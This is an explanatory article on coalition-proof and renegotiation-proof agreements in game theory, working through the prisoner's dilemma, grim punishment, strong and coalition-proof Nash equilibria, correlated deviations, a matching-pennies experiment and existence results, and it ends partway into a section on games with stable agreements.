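# Coalition-proof and renegotiation-proof agreements

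## What does it mean for an agreement to enforce itself?

Coalition-proofness and renegotiation-proofness are two tests that game theorists apply to agreements. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Roughly, an agreement is coalition-proof if no subgroup of the parties has a believable plan for breaking it together, and renegotiation-proof if the parties never reach a point where all of them would rather replace it. The tests matter most where nobody outside the agreement will enforce it, as with most treaties between states, or with a price-fixing cartel whose members cannot realistically sue one another for breaking the agreement. They also matter for ordinary contracts, because the signers can usually agree to rewrite them.

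The subject grew out of the mathematician John Nash's distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), Nash described a cooperative game as one whose players can talk and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. His own theory dealt with games in which each player acts alone and without communication. The label "non-cooperative" is misleading, because players in such a game may well cooperate, but no outside party can enforce their contracts, so their cooperation has to be self-enforcing (dictionary entry *Non-Cooperative Game*, 2005). A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that the parties keep because keeping it serves them. A *binding agreement* is one that an outside mechanism enforces, so that a signatory cannot profit by breaking it.

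### Games and equilibria

A *game*, in Nash's definition, consists of a set of players, a list of *strategies* for each player, and a *payoff* for each player under every combination of strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has two players with three strategies each, and the payoffs might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A strategy is a complete plan, so a strategy for chess specifies a move for every position the player could face. It may also involve chance, such as throwing rock a third of the time. The payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about in the outcome, including any concern for her opponent.

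The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this shape at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same terms: confess while your partner stays silent, and you go free while he serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole; if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Without the story, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (stay silent) or defect (confess). Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

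| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 0 by defecting instead of −1 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better either way, and the same is true for the column player, so both defect and earn 0. The outcome (0, 0) is *Pareto-dominated*, which means that another available outcome, here (2, 2) from mutual cooperation, is better for everyone.

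A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Write $p_i(s)$ for player $i$'s payoff from the combination $s$, and $p_i(s; r_i)$ for the payoff after $i$ alone switches to $r_i$. The condition is then $p_i(s) \ge p_i(s; r_i)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $r_i$. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in a country where everyone else drives on the left. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma the only one is mutual defection. (One of the small examples in Nash's paper is in fact a prisoner's dilemma on a harsher scale: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 10 and −10 when one player defects alone, −1 each for mutual defection.)

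Suppose the two players can talk first and promise each other to cooperate. If they play only once, the promise has no force, because each player's payoff is 1 higher from breaking it, whether or not the other keeps it. An agreement with no outside enforcer therefore has to be at least a Nash equilibrium.

### Repetition and grim punishment

In a *repeated game*, the same players play a single game over and over, and everyone can see what happened before. For example, two shops that set new prices every Monday are playing a repeated game. A strategy in such a game specifies a move for every date and every possible history, so a player can reward or punish what the other did last week.

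Players usually give later payoffs less weight. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 next week counts as 1.8 today, and a payoff of 2 the week after counts as 1.62. Farrell and Maskin use average payoffs, $(1-\delta)(u_1 + \delta u_2 + \delta^2 u_3 + \dots)$, where $u_t$ is the payoff in period $t$. The factor $1-\delta$ only rescales the sum, so that a payoff of 2 in every period gives an average of 2.

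The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives a simple way to sustain cooperation, the grim strategy: start by cooperating, carry on as long as nobody has defected, and after any defection defect for ever. Permanent mutual defection after any cheating is *grim punishment*. If both players follow the strategy, each averages 2. A player who cheats gets 3 once and 0 in every later period, which averages $3(1-\delta)$. Cheating does not pay if

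$$2 \ge 3(1-\delta), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a player who cheats averages 0.3 per period, compared with 2 from keeping the agreement. At δ = 0.2, cheating averages 2.4, so the agreement collapses. The minimum δ needed to sustain the agreement rises with the payoff from cheating. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 3/5.

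The players must also be willing to carry out the threat, which Nash equilibrium does not guarantee. A shopkeeper who vows to burn down his own shop if a rival opens next door may frighten the rival off, and then he never has to carry out the threat. *Subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such bluffs by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every *subgame*, meaning the rest of the game after any history, including histories that would never occur if the players followed the plan. Grim punishment meets this requirement. Once both players expect defection for ever, a player who cooperates for one period gets −1 instead of 0 and changes nothing afterwards, so neither has a reason to cooperate.

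If anything, repetition makes too many outcomes possible. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain in subgame-perfect equilibrium any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the other can hold him to, which here is 0. These include (2, 2), but also payoffs as poor as (0.1, 0.1), and permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium too. Most applications focus on the good equilibria, and Farrell and Maskin observe that this seems to presuppose a negotiation before play begins.

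### Coalitions and the core

In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray defines a *coalition* as any non-empty set of players, from a single player to the *grand coalition* of everyone. Its members can act jointly, as when two of three flatmates agree to outvote the third on the cleaning rota. Cooperative theory starts from a description of what each coalition $S$ could obtain. Under *transferable utility*, the assumption that players can shift payoff among themselves by side payments, a single number $v(S)$ is enough. For example, if two firms can earn 10 million together, they can divide it however they like, so we only need to record the total. Nash thought the assumption unnecessarily restrictive, since one can include any transfers that are really possible as moves in the game.

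The *core* is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone. In the prisoner's dilemma with side payments, a player acting alone can guarantee himself 0 by defecting, and the two players together can make 4. The core therefore contains every division of 4 that gives each player at least 0, including lopsided ones like (3.5, 0.5).

With three players, the core can be empty. Suppose three players divide 1 unit by majority vote, so that any two of them can take the whole. A division $(a, b, c)$ is in the core only if every pair already gets the full unit: $a+b \ge 1$, $a+c \ge 1$ and $b+c \ge 1$. Adding these inequalities gives $2(a+b+c) \ge 3$, but the players have only 1 unit to divide, so $2(a+b+c) = 2$. Some pair can therefore always do better by cutting out the third player.

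The definition of the core assumes that a coalition that leaves an agreement can hold its own members to the new division. This is reasonable if an outside party can enforce the division. Otherwise, when two of three players form a coalition, the excluded player can offer either of them a better deal, and the new agreement may last no longer than the old one.

### Agreements that the parties can reopen

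Without binding agreements, the two prisoners can rely only on incentives, such as the fear of grim punishment. If they can sign a binding contract to cooperate that nobody can undo, the enforcer penalises a defector by more than the 1 he stood to gain, and the dilemma disappears even in a single play. A binding agreement that the parties can reopen lies between these extremes. Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, study agreements that bind permanently unless every existing signatory consents to a change. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998) distinguishes between reversible actions, which let players go on bargaining after they implement an agreement, and irreversible actions, which require them to leave the game.

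A right to reopen an agreement by unanimous consent can undermine it, even though nobody has to accept a change that hurts him. Suppose the two prisoners each give an agent a deposit worth 2, with instructions to burn both deposits if anyone defects. Against a cooperating partner, a defector now gains 1 and loses 2, so the promise to cooperate holds. But if the prisoners can jointly cancel the instructions, both will prefer to recover their deposits after a defection, and a player who foresees this will defect. The victim might demand part of the defector's deposit in return for her consent, in which case some deterrence survives, though how much depends on the bargaining. The problem does not arise if the agent ignores all later instructions.

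### What Nash equilibrium misses once players can talk

Nash built his equilibrium for players who do not communicate, and his condition considers only one player changing plans at a time. Players who can negotiate an agreement can presumably also negotiate a joint departure from it. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) considered players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. They argued that a self-enforcing agreement must be a Nash equilibrium, but that this is not sufficient, because a coalition can in general arrange a plausible departure that benefits all its members.

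Suppose three partners in a firm can each stay or leave. If all stay, each gets 2. If one leaves alone, that partner gets 0 and the two who remain still get 2 each. If two leave, they get 3 each and the one left behind gets 0. If all three leave, each gets 1. Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium, because a partner who leaves alone falls from 2 to 0. No other outcome is better for all three. Yet any two partners can gain 1 each by agreeing to leave together, and neither then wants to back out, because staying after all would bring 2 instead of 3.

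Talk does not always work so smoothly. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If they split, the one hunting hare gets 8 and the one hunting stag gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, and the pair would prefer stag. But a hunter who privately intends to catch hares also wants his partner to hunt stag, because he then gets 8 instead of 7, so he will promise to hunt stag whatever his plans. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the game theorist Robert Aumann's conjecture that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". Other experiments, reported in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, partly supported the conjecture. Communication moved play toward the equilibrium that was better for both, but its effect depended on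 the payoff structure, and agreements to play a Nash equilibrium could be fragile.

The other weakness concerns threats, and grim punishment is the clearest case. It is subgame-perfect because neither player gains by relenting alone, but if both relent together, each gets 2 in every period instead of 0. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, imagine the injured player offering to overlook the offence "just this once". In their longer paper, they also argue from consistency that if negotiation leads the players to a good equilibrium before play begins, the same kind of negotiation should lead them back to a good one after a defection.

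A player who cheats and expects to be forgiven gets 3 now and 2 in every later period. His average payoff is $3(1-\delta) + 2\delta = 3 - \delta$. For every δ below 1, this exceeds the 2 he would get by keeping the agreement, so he gains by cheating even if he is patient enough to be deterred by grim punishment.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that no offence should affect what the players do next, because the past is sunk. Farrell and Maskin do not go that far, because it would rule out all threats and with them any cooperation that rests on repetition. A less strict requirement is that the injured player would not want to cancel the punishment. Theorists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof when its punishments meet some version of this requirement, though they disagree about the exact one.

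Joint deviations raise a similar question about how strict the test for an agreement should be. Aumann's strong equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by any coalition. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider that too strict, since the members of some coalitions would not stick to their own deviation. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium counts only the deviations they would stick to. Does every game have an agreement that passes either test? If outside enforcement is available, do the parties do better with contracts they can reopen or with contracts they cannot? And when any majority can take everything, what stops the winners from then taking from each other?

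## When should a group's plan to deviate be believed?

The strictest answer is to believe any plan that would benefit everyone in the group. Robert Aumann turned this answer into a definition in 1959. A *strategy profile* is a combination of strategies, one for each player. A profile is a *strong equilibrium* if no coalition can switch to other strategies, while everyone else keeps to the profile, so that all the coalition's members gain. Write $p_i(s; t_S)$ for player $i$'s payoff after the members of coalition $S$ switch from the profile $s$ to the strategies $t_S$. Then $s$ is a strong equilibrium if no coalition $S$ has strategies $t_S$ with

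$$p_i(s; t_S) > p_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

Driving on the left is a strong equilibrium in a country where everyone does it. A group of drivers who moved to the right together would meet the others head-on, and the whole population would gain nothing by changing sides.

A single player counts as a coalition, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The grand coalition of all players also counts, so no other outcome can be better for everyone than a strong equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma therefore has no strong equilibrium. Its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players would gain by switching together to mutual cooperation.

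*Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses this game to show why Aumann's requirement is too demanding. Each player would break a plan to cooperate, so the plan should not rule out mutual defection as an equilibrium.

### The recursive definition

Bernheim and colleagues allowed joint deviations but counted only credible ones. A coalition's deviation is credible, or *self-enforcing*, if no smaller coalition within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all the smaller coalition's members. A profile is a *coalition-proof Nash equilibrium* if no coalition, including the grand coalition, has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. The definition of "self-enforcing" refers to itself but is not circular, because each step considers a smaller coalition, down to single players, whose deviations always count as self-enforcing.

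The 1987 definition has a different form, which Moreno and Wooders prove equivalent. It starts with games for one player and works upwards.

With one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy gives her more.

In a two-player game, fixing one player's strategy leaves the other with a one-player game. A profile is self-enforcing if each player's strategy is optimal in that one-player game, which means the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof because it is the only Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium where both hunt stag is coalition-proof, but the one where both hunt hare is not, because both hunters do better hunting stag. The definition therefore assumes that hunters who talk will reach the better equilibrium, which Aumann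 doubted.

In a three-player game, fixing one player's strategy leaves a two-player game between the others. A strategy profile is self-enforcing if, whichever player's strategy is fixed, the other two players' strategies form a coalition-proof equilibrium of the game between them. A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile is better for all three players.

In general, a profile is self-enforcing if, for every coalition $S$ other than the grand coalition, the strategies of $S$ are coalition-proof in the game its members play while everyone else keeps to the profile. A profile is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing profile gives every player a higher payoff.

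Under the rule, an agreement that all three partners stay in their firm is not self-enforcing, because any two of them have a credible plan to leave together.

An agreement that all three partners leave is self-enforcing. Once one partner is certain to leave, the other two face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both stay and 1 if both leave. If only one of them leaves, that partner gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both therefore leave. Any Nash equilibrium that would be better for all three is vulnerable to a plan by two partners to leave together, so the only coalition-proof agreement is for all three to leave and break up the firm.

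### A game in which the better agreement fails

In the next game, the credible deviation harms one player, and everyone ends up worse off as a result. Three players, A, B and C, each have two strategies. The table lists their payoffs in that order.

| | C plays C1 | C plays C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1 and B1** | 0, 0, 10 | −2, −2, 0 |
| **A2 and B2** | 1, 1, −5 | −1, −1, 5 |
| **A1 and B2, or A2 and B1** | −5, −5, 0 | −5, −5, 0 |

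A and B have the same interests and need to match each other. C wants to play C1 if they choose A1 and B1, and C2 if they choose A2 and B2. The game has two Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises: (A1, B1, C1), with payoffs of 0, 0 and 10, and (A2, B2, C2), with payoffs of −1, −1 and 5. All three players prefer (A1, B1, C1).

But suppose all three players make the better agreement, and A and B then talk alone. While C plays C1, they can switch to A2 and B2, which raises their payoffs from 0 to 1 each and lowers C's from 10 to −5. Their plan is credible because a player who backed out alone would get −5 instead of 1, so the better agreement is not self-enforcing.

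At (A2, B2, C2), A and B already get −1 each, the most they can both get while C plays C2. A and C cannot both gain while B plays B2, because C already gets her highest possible payoff given B2. The same holds for B and C while A plays A2. Only the grand coalition can improve on this outcome, by moving to (A1, B1, C1), but A and B would then break that agreement. So (A2, B2, C2) is coalition-proof even though another equilibrium is better for everyone.

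The game has no strong equilibrium. A and B both gain by deviating together from (A1, B1, C1), and all three players gain by deviating together from (A2, B2, C2). In another equilibrium, C plays C1 while A and B randomise independently, A playing A1 and B playing B1 with probability 6/11 each, but A and B both gain by switching together to A2 and B2.

A and B would be better off if they could not talk in private. Their plan works only while C believes in the original agreement. If she expects them to deviate, she plays C2, and A and B get −1 each instead of 0. In general, coalition-proofness assumes that outsiders keep to the agreement while a coalition deviates. This assumption suits secret plans and simultaneous moves better than plans that outsiders can discover in time to respond.

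Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, applied the definition to oligopoly, incumbents' attempts to keep new firms out of a market, cooperation over a finite number of periods, and the design of rules for collective choice.

### May the deviators recruit outsiders?

Under the definition, only members of the group that has already deviated can deviate further. If A and B plan a deviation, either of them might back out, but A cannot drop B and make a new deal with C. *Coalitional Rationalizability* (Ambrus, 2006) calls such limits on who may agree with whom "debatable restrictions".

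*An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set* (Chander, 2015) illustrates the problem with two factories, firms 1 and 2, whose smoke harms a laundry, firm 3. Alone, the firms earn \$3,000, \$8,000 and \$24,000 respectively. Together, firms 1 and 2 can earn \$15,000, firms 1 and 3 can earn \$31,000, firms 2 and 3 can earn \$36,000, and all three can earn \$40,000. The core is empty because satisfying every pair would require at least \$41,000, half the sum of what the three pairs can earn, and the three firms can earn only \$40,000.

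Under a three-way agreement, firm 1 gets 5,250, firm 2 gets 9,750 and firm 3 gets 25,000. Firms 2 and 3 can both do better by leaving and splitting their 36,000 as 10,000 and 26,000. Neither would then leave the other to act alone, so their plan is credible under the rule that considers only further deviations by smaller groups within the deviating group. But firm 2 can next abandon firm 3 for firm 1, splitting 15,000 so that firm 1 gets 4,000 and firm 2 gets 11,000. Firm 3 then gets 24,000, less than the 25,000 it gave up, so it had reason to reconsider leaving the original agreement.

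But firm 3 can then win firm 1 back with a split of 5,000 and 26,000, which leaves firm 2 with 8,000. If outsiders may join, the groups no longer shrink, and the deals can continue in a cycle forever. The best defence of the original restriction is also that, without it, the recursion has no smallest case to start from. Chander notes that the 1987 paper acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote.

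His own solution is to call a deviation credible if no other credible deviation upsets it, with the same test applied to each further deviation without end. The credible deviations then form a stable set, in which none upsets another and every deviation outside the set is upset by one inside it. The stable set is an old idea of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, applied here to deviations.

The smoke example has pairwise deals with this property. Suppose firm 1 gets 5,000, firm 2 gets 10,000 and firm 3 gets 26,000 in whichever pair they join. Nobody can gain by changing partners on those terms. If a pair pays one partner more, the other gets less, and the excluded firm can attract the underpaid partner by offering those same terms.

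Now that deviators can recruit outsiders, an agreement among all three firms that pays 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 survives. Firms 2 and 3 could still leave and take, for example, 10,500 and 25,500, but firm 1 could then attract firm 3 with 26,000, and firm 2 would be back at 8,000. Under the 1987 rule, the plan by firms 2 and 3 would count as credible, because neither gains by leaving the pair on its own. The original division of 5,250, 9,750 and 25,000 still fails, because the standard terms are better for both firm 2 and firm 3.

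The comparison with Bernheim and colleagues is loose, because Chander's firms can divide a coalition's earnings as they please after forming it. Players without an enforcer must also rely on incentives inside the coalition. The restriction to insiders makes sense if players negotiate in one room and leave one at a time, each committed to a strategy, because only those still in the room can revise their plans. It is much harder to defend if players can telephone one another right up to the moment they act. Chander's alternative has an existence proof only for three-player games in which merging never leaves a group worse off, and for games with any number of players in which a newcomer adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one.

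Ambrus avoids the issue by having a coalition's members agree to rule out some strategies without specifying which of the remaining ones they will play. They accept such a restriction only if each member expects a higher payoff under it than from any strategy it excludes, whatever that member believes outsiders will do. Other coalitions can then add restrictions to those already in place.

His voting example shows the steps. Three voters can keep the status quo or, with two votes, replace it with A or B. Each voter gets 2 from her favourite outcome, 1 from the next and 0 from the last, and loses a small amount ε, less than 1, if she votes. Voter 1 ranks A first and the status quo last, voter 2 ranks A first and B last, and voter 3 ranks B first and A last. Each outcome is possible in some Nash equilibrium.

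Voter 3 will never vote for A. Voters 1 and 2 can therefore guarantee themselves 2 − ε each by both voting for A, while anything else gives either of them at most 1. So they vote for A, and voter 3 abstains to save ε. This result doesn't depend on assuming at the outset that the players will reach an equilibrium. In other games the procedure may leave several outcomes, but it never eliminates them all.

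### What counts as a gain?

In the definitions so far, every member of a deviating coalition must be strictly better off. In a weak deviation, at least one member gains and none loses. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (1999), in *On coalition-proof Nash equilibria in common agency games*, compare the two resulting versions of coalition-proofness in common agency games, where several parties try to influence the same agent.

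For strong equilibrium the effect of the change is simple. Weak deviations include all the strict ones, so fewer agreements survive. For coalition-proofness it can go either way, because a more generous idea of a gain also makes it easier to upset a deviation. Here is a three-player game in which the two versions give opposite answers:

| | C plays C1 | C plays C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1 and B1** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
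| **A2 and B2** | 2, 3, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| **A1 and B2, or A2 and B1** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If every member of a deviating group must strictly gain, (A1, B1, C1) is coalition-proof. B would like to move with A to A2 and B2, but A would still get 2, so she has no reason to take part. The other equilibrium without randomisation, (A2, B2, C2), is not coalition-proof because all three would get 2 instead of 1 by moving together to (A1, B1, C1).

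If weak gains are enough, A joins B's deviation despite gaining nothing from it. Because A and B would deviate from (A1, B1, C1), it is no longer a credible alternative to (A2, B2, C2), and each player is left with a payoff of 1. A's willingness to help B hurts C, and it leaves A and B worse off too.

Whether every member of a deviating group must gain, or merely not lose, depends on what an indifferent player will do. Moreno and Wooders reject weak gains in games with private information because a member who gains nothing has no clear incentive to join. They also find it too demanding to require strict gains for everyone in every situation, since a player who is indifferent in one possible situation could never take part. They instead require that no member lose in any situation and that every member gain in at least one. Even a tiny side payment could persuade an indifferent player to join,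 so requiring strict gains is easiest to defend where side payments are impossible.

Ties cause trouble in two-player games as well. Shinohara (2020), in *A theory of coalition-proofness and its applications*, gives this example, with the row player's payoff first:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **b** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The profile (a, c) is coalition-proof because neither player can gain alone and both get the most the game offers. Yet both strategies are *weakly dominated*, meaning that each player has another strategy that is never worse and sometimes better. The row player does just as well with b as with a if the column player chooses c, and better if the column player chooses d. For the column player, d likewise weakly dominates c. Two cautious players would therefore switch to b and d and end up with 2 each.

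Shinohara shows that this cannot happen in a class of economic games where players choose quantities and each player's payoff depends on the others' choices only through an aggregate, such as total output. In these games, each player chooses a smaller quantity when the others choose larger ones, and an increase in the aggregate either always helps the players or always hurts them. Standard models of competing producers and of contributions to a public good fit this description.

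In these games, though, every Nash equilibrium without randomisation is coalition-proof, so the new requirement excludes none of them. This is because producers, as in a cartel, can gain together only by cutting output, but once the others have cut theirs, each wants to produce more.

### Deviators who coordinate their moves

Bernheim and colleagues let players randomise, but only independently. People who can talk may instead toss one coin and all act on the result. Moreno and Wooders use three-player matching pennies to show why this matters. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, player 3 pays players 1 and 2 a penny each. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 each pay player 3 a penny.

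The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, players 1 and 2 choose the same side and player 3 chooses the other. In the third, everyone picks heads or tails with equal probability, so all three players match a quarter of the time and players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny on average. In each equilibrium, players 1 and 2 can do better by deviating together. If player 3 always plays tails, they can both play tails and win a penny each. If he randomises, they can both play heads and break even on average. Neither would want to back out of these plans, so the game has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium.

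There is still an obvious way to play the game. Players 1 and 2 toss a coin out of player 3's sight to decide whether both choose heads or both choose tails, while player 3 picks a side at random. Each player's average payoff is 0. No player gains by changing plans alone, players 1 and 2 cannot do better together against a random opponent, and player 3 shares no interests with either of them. The arrangement therefore passes even Aumann's strict test. Players 1 and 2 could not carry it out by randomising independently, because they would sometimes choose different sides.

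A *correlated strategy* assigns a probability to each combination of actions. Moreno and Wooders imagine a mediator who draws a combination and sends each player a sealed envelope with a recommended action, which the player can ignore. A coalition deviates by giving its unopened envelopes to its own mediator, who reads them and issues new recommendations. A *coalition-proof correlated equilibrium* is a correlated strategy from which no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. The recursion is the same as before, but the players have more agreements and deviations to choose from.

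The wider choice can also destroy agreements. Two firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. They lose 2 each if both enter and get 0 if neither does. If just one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. In one Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2 and loses 1/2 on average. This equilibrium is coalition-proof under the 1987 definition, because each of the other equilibria leaves one firm worse off, with −1.

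Suppose the firms first announce their intentions, each saying "enter" with probability 3/4. If the announcements differ, each firm does what it announced. If they match, each firm enters with probability 1/2. The announcements differ 3/8 of the time, and a firm then averages 0. It averages −1/2 the rest of the time, so its overall average is −5/16. Both firms do better than in the original equilibrium and neither has a reason to depart from the plan, so the original equilibrium is not coalition-proof when firms can correlate their moves.

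It also matters when the players talk. In the game of chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, he gets 2 and the other gets 7. If a mediator picks each of the three crash-free outcomes a third of the time, each driver gets 5 on average. Moreno and Wooders reject this agreement because the drivers could agree in advance to both swerve half the time and to each go straight alone a quarter of the time, which gives each an average of 5.25.

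In 1995, Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg proposed a version in which players plan deviations only after reading their recommendations. In this version, the agreement survives. A driver who has read "go straight" knows that the other will swerve, so he expects a payoff of 7, the most he can get, and has no reason to renegotiate.

### A laboratory test

*An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games* (Moreno and Wooders, 1998) reports an experiment with three-player matching pennies. Subjects were recruited in groups of twelve for one-hour sessions, but only nine took part in seven of the sessions. Each subject sat at a computer and played once, as Blue, Red or White, with two strangers. Players chose circle or square, because "heads" and "tails" might have suggested tossing a coin. If all three chose the same shape, Blue and Red earned \$7.50 each and White earned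 nothing. Otherwise White earned \$15 and the others nothing.

Before choosing, the players had 15 minutes to exchange typed messages. Each could write to both of the others or privately to either one. The experimenters kept everyone anonymous, so that nobody could punish a broken promise later or credibly offer to share the winnings. They ruled out repeated play partly because it would have let the players renegotiate.

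The results of the 69 games were as follows:

| | White chose circle | White chose square |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue and Red both chose circle** | 18 | 15 |
| **Blue and Red both chose square** | 13 | 13 |
| **Blue and Red chose differently** | 6 | 4 |

Blue and Red matched each other in 59 of 69 games. If they had randomised independently with equal probabilities, they would have matched in about half. They won 31 games, or 45 per cent, which is not significantly different from the half that the correlated equilibrium predicts. They would have won a quarter in the Nash equilibrium with randomisation and none in the other two Nash equilibria. Statistical tests rejected Nash equilibrium as an explanation.

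The ten mismatches do not fit the correlated equilibrium either, which gives them probability zero. Moreno and Wooders account for them by allowing for mistakes. Their experiment is good evidence that people who can talk will plan and randomise together, but it barely tests the recursive part of the definition, because Blue and Red had identical interests and so were never tempted to betray each other. The predicted outcome also survives every joint deviation, credible or not, so the results cannot distinguish coalition-proofness from Aumann's stricter requirement. A game in which some profitable plans are credible and others are not would test the difference.

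The private messages mattered because Blue and Red could plan without White. In many real negotiations, some groups can't talk privately. According to the 1998 paper, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1996) extended the correlated version to cases where only certain coalitions can form. In the game of A, B and C, the better agreement, (A1, B1, C1), would be safe if A and B were kept from talking alone.

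### Coalitions of one person's possible types

The same question about credible plans arises when one person has private information and chooses how much of it to disclose. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) study this problem with a sender and a receiver. The sender's private information is his *type*, which determines the messages he can send, since he may have evidence that other types lack. All types want the same thing from the receiver. Here a coalition is a set of types, such as "every seller whose product is good", although the sender has only one type.

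An equilibrium fails if some group of types could announce a joint deviation that would benefit every member once the receiver correctly understood who was taking part. The group must consist of exactly the types that want to join and have the evidence to do so. Unlike the deceived player C, the receiver hears the announcement and responds to it.

In one of their examples, conditions are equally likely to favour a left-wing or a right-wing policy, and a centrist incumbent knows which. He can reveal this or stay silent, and he cares only about re-election. A voter gets 1 from a challenger who suits the conditions, 0 from one who does not, and 0.9 from the incumbent. If he reveals the conditions, she elects the matching challenger. If she learns nothing from his silence, she expects only 0.5 from a challenger and keeps the incumbent.

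In other equilibria, the politician always loses. For instance, the voter might treat silence as a near-certain sign of right-wing conditions and elect the right-wing challenger. This inference is unjustified, because both types of politician have the same reason to stay silent. The politician could point out that he would say nothing in either case, so his silence should not change the voter's opinion. Both types gain if she accepts this, and only the equilibrium in which both stay silent is coalition-proof.

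The criterion does not always favour the sender. In another example, his type has a quality (high or low) and an irrelevant feature (A or B), with all four combinations equally likely. His payoff is the square root of the probability that the receiver assigns to high quality, minus a penalty if she learns anything about the feature. If all types say nothing, each gets √0.5, or about 0.71. But the two high-quality types can prove their quality without revealing the feature, which gives them 1 each. The low-quality types cannot copy them and drop to 0.

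Before he learns his type, the sender would prefer that all types stay silent, since disclosure lowers his average payoff from 0.71 to 0.5. Once he knows his quality is high, he no longer has a reason to stay silent for the sake of the low types he might have been.

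## Do coalition-proof agreements exist, and can they be computed?

Three-player matching pennies has no coalition-proof agreement unless the players can randomise together. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) adapts a game from Bernheim and colleagues that has no coalition-proof agreement even when they can. Three players divide five coins by each voting for a ranking of the players. If at least two vote for the same ranking, the player ranked first gets three coins, the second gets two and the last gets none. If all three votes differ, nobody gets anything.

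Suppose all three agree to vote for the ranking 1, 2, 3. No player can change the result alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But players 2 and 3 can switch together to the ranking 2, 3, 1, which raises player 2 from 2 coins to 3 and player 3 from 0 to 2. Player 2 then has the most anyone can get, and player 3 gets nothing if she backs out, so the plan is credible. If all three settle on 2, 3, 1 instead, players 3 and 1 can gain in the same way by switching to 3, 1, 2.

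A lottery divides the coins more evenly. If the players draw one of the six rankings at random and all vote for it, each gets 5/3 coins on average. But players 2 and 3 can ignore the draw and vote for the ranking 2, 3, 1 every time, which gives player 2 three coins and player 3 two.

Other lotteries have the same weakness. If the players are numbered from the highest average payoff to the lowest, player 2 averages at most 2.5 of the five coins and player 3 at most 5/3, so both gain by voting for 2, 3, 1. In matching pennies, correlation helped two players hide their joint choice from the third. Here, as in the majority vote with an empty core, the problem is that no lottery can give every pair everything there is to divide.

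Player 3 must also want to keep to the plan. Liu and colleagues argue that she could get more than 2 only by voting with player 1, and that if doing so gave her that much, she would have broken the original agreement on her own. The argument works for the agreements above, but it fails to cover lotteries in which player 1 sometimes votes with player 2.

For example, suppose players 2 and 3 toss a coin and both vote for either 3, 1, 2 or 2, 1, 3, while player 1 separately tosses a coin between 3, 2, 1 and 2, 3, 1. Players 2 and 3 average 1.5 each, and neither gains by deciding alone, before the tosses, to vote differently. If they instead agree to vote for 2, 3, 1, player 3 can raise her average from 2 to 2.5 by voting for 3, 2, 1. But they can credibly agree that player 2 will vote for 2, 3, 1 and player 3 for 3, 2, 1. Player 1's coin then decides between the two, and each of them averages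 2.5. The original agreement therefore still fails, but the published proof needs an extra step.

### Games that do have stable agreements

According to *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015), having a strong equilibrium is an important but uncommon property for a game. Some useful classes of games have it, including certain *congestion games*, in which players choose among resources such as roads, and each resource becomes worse for its users as more players use it.

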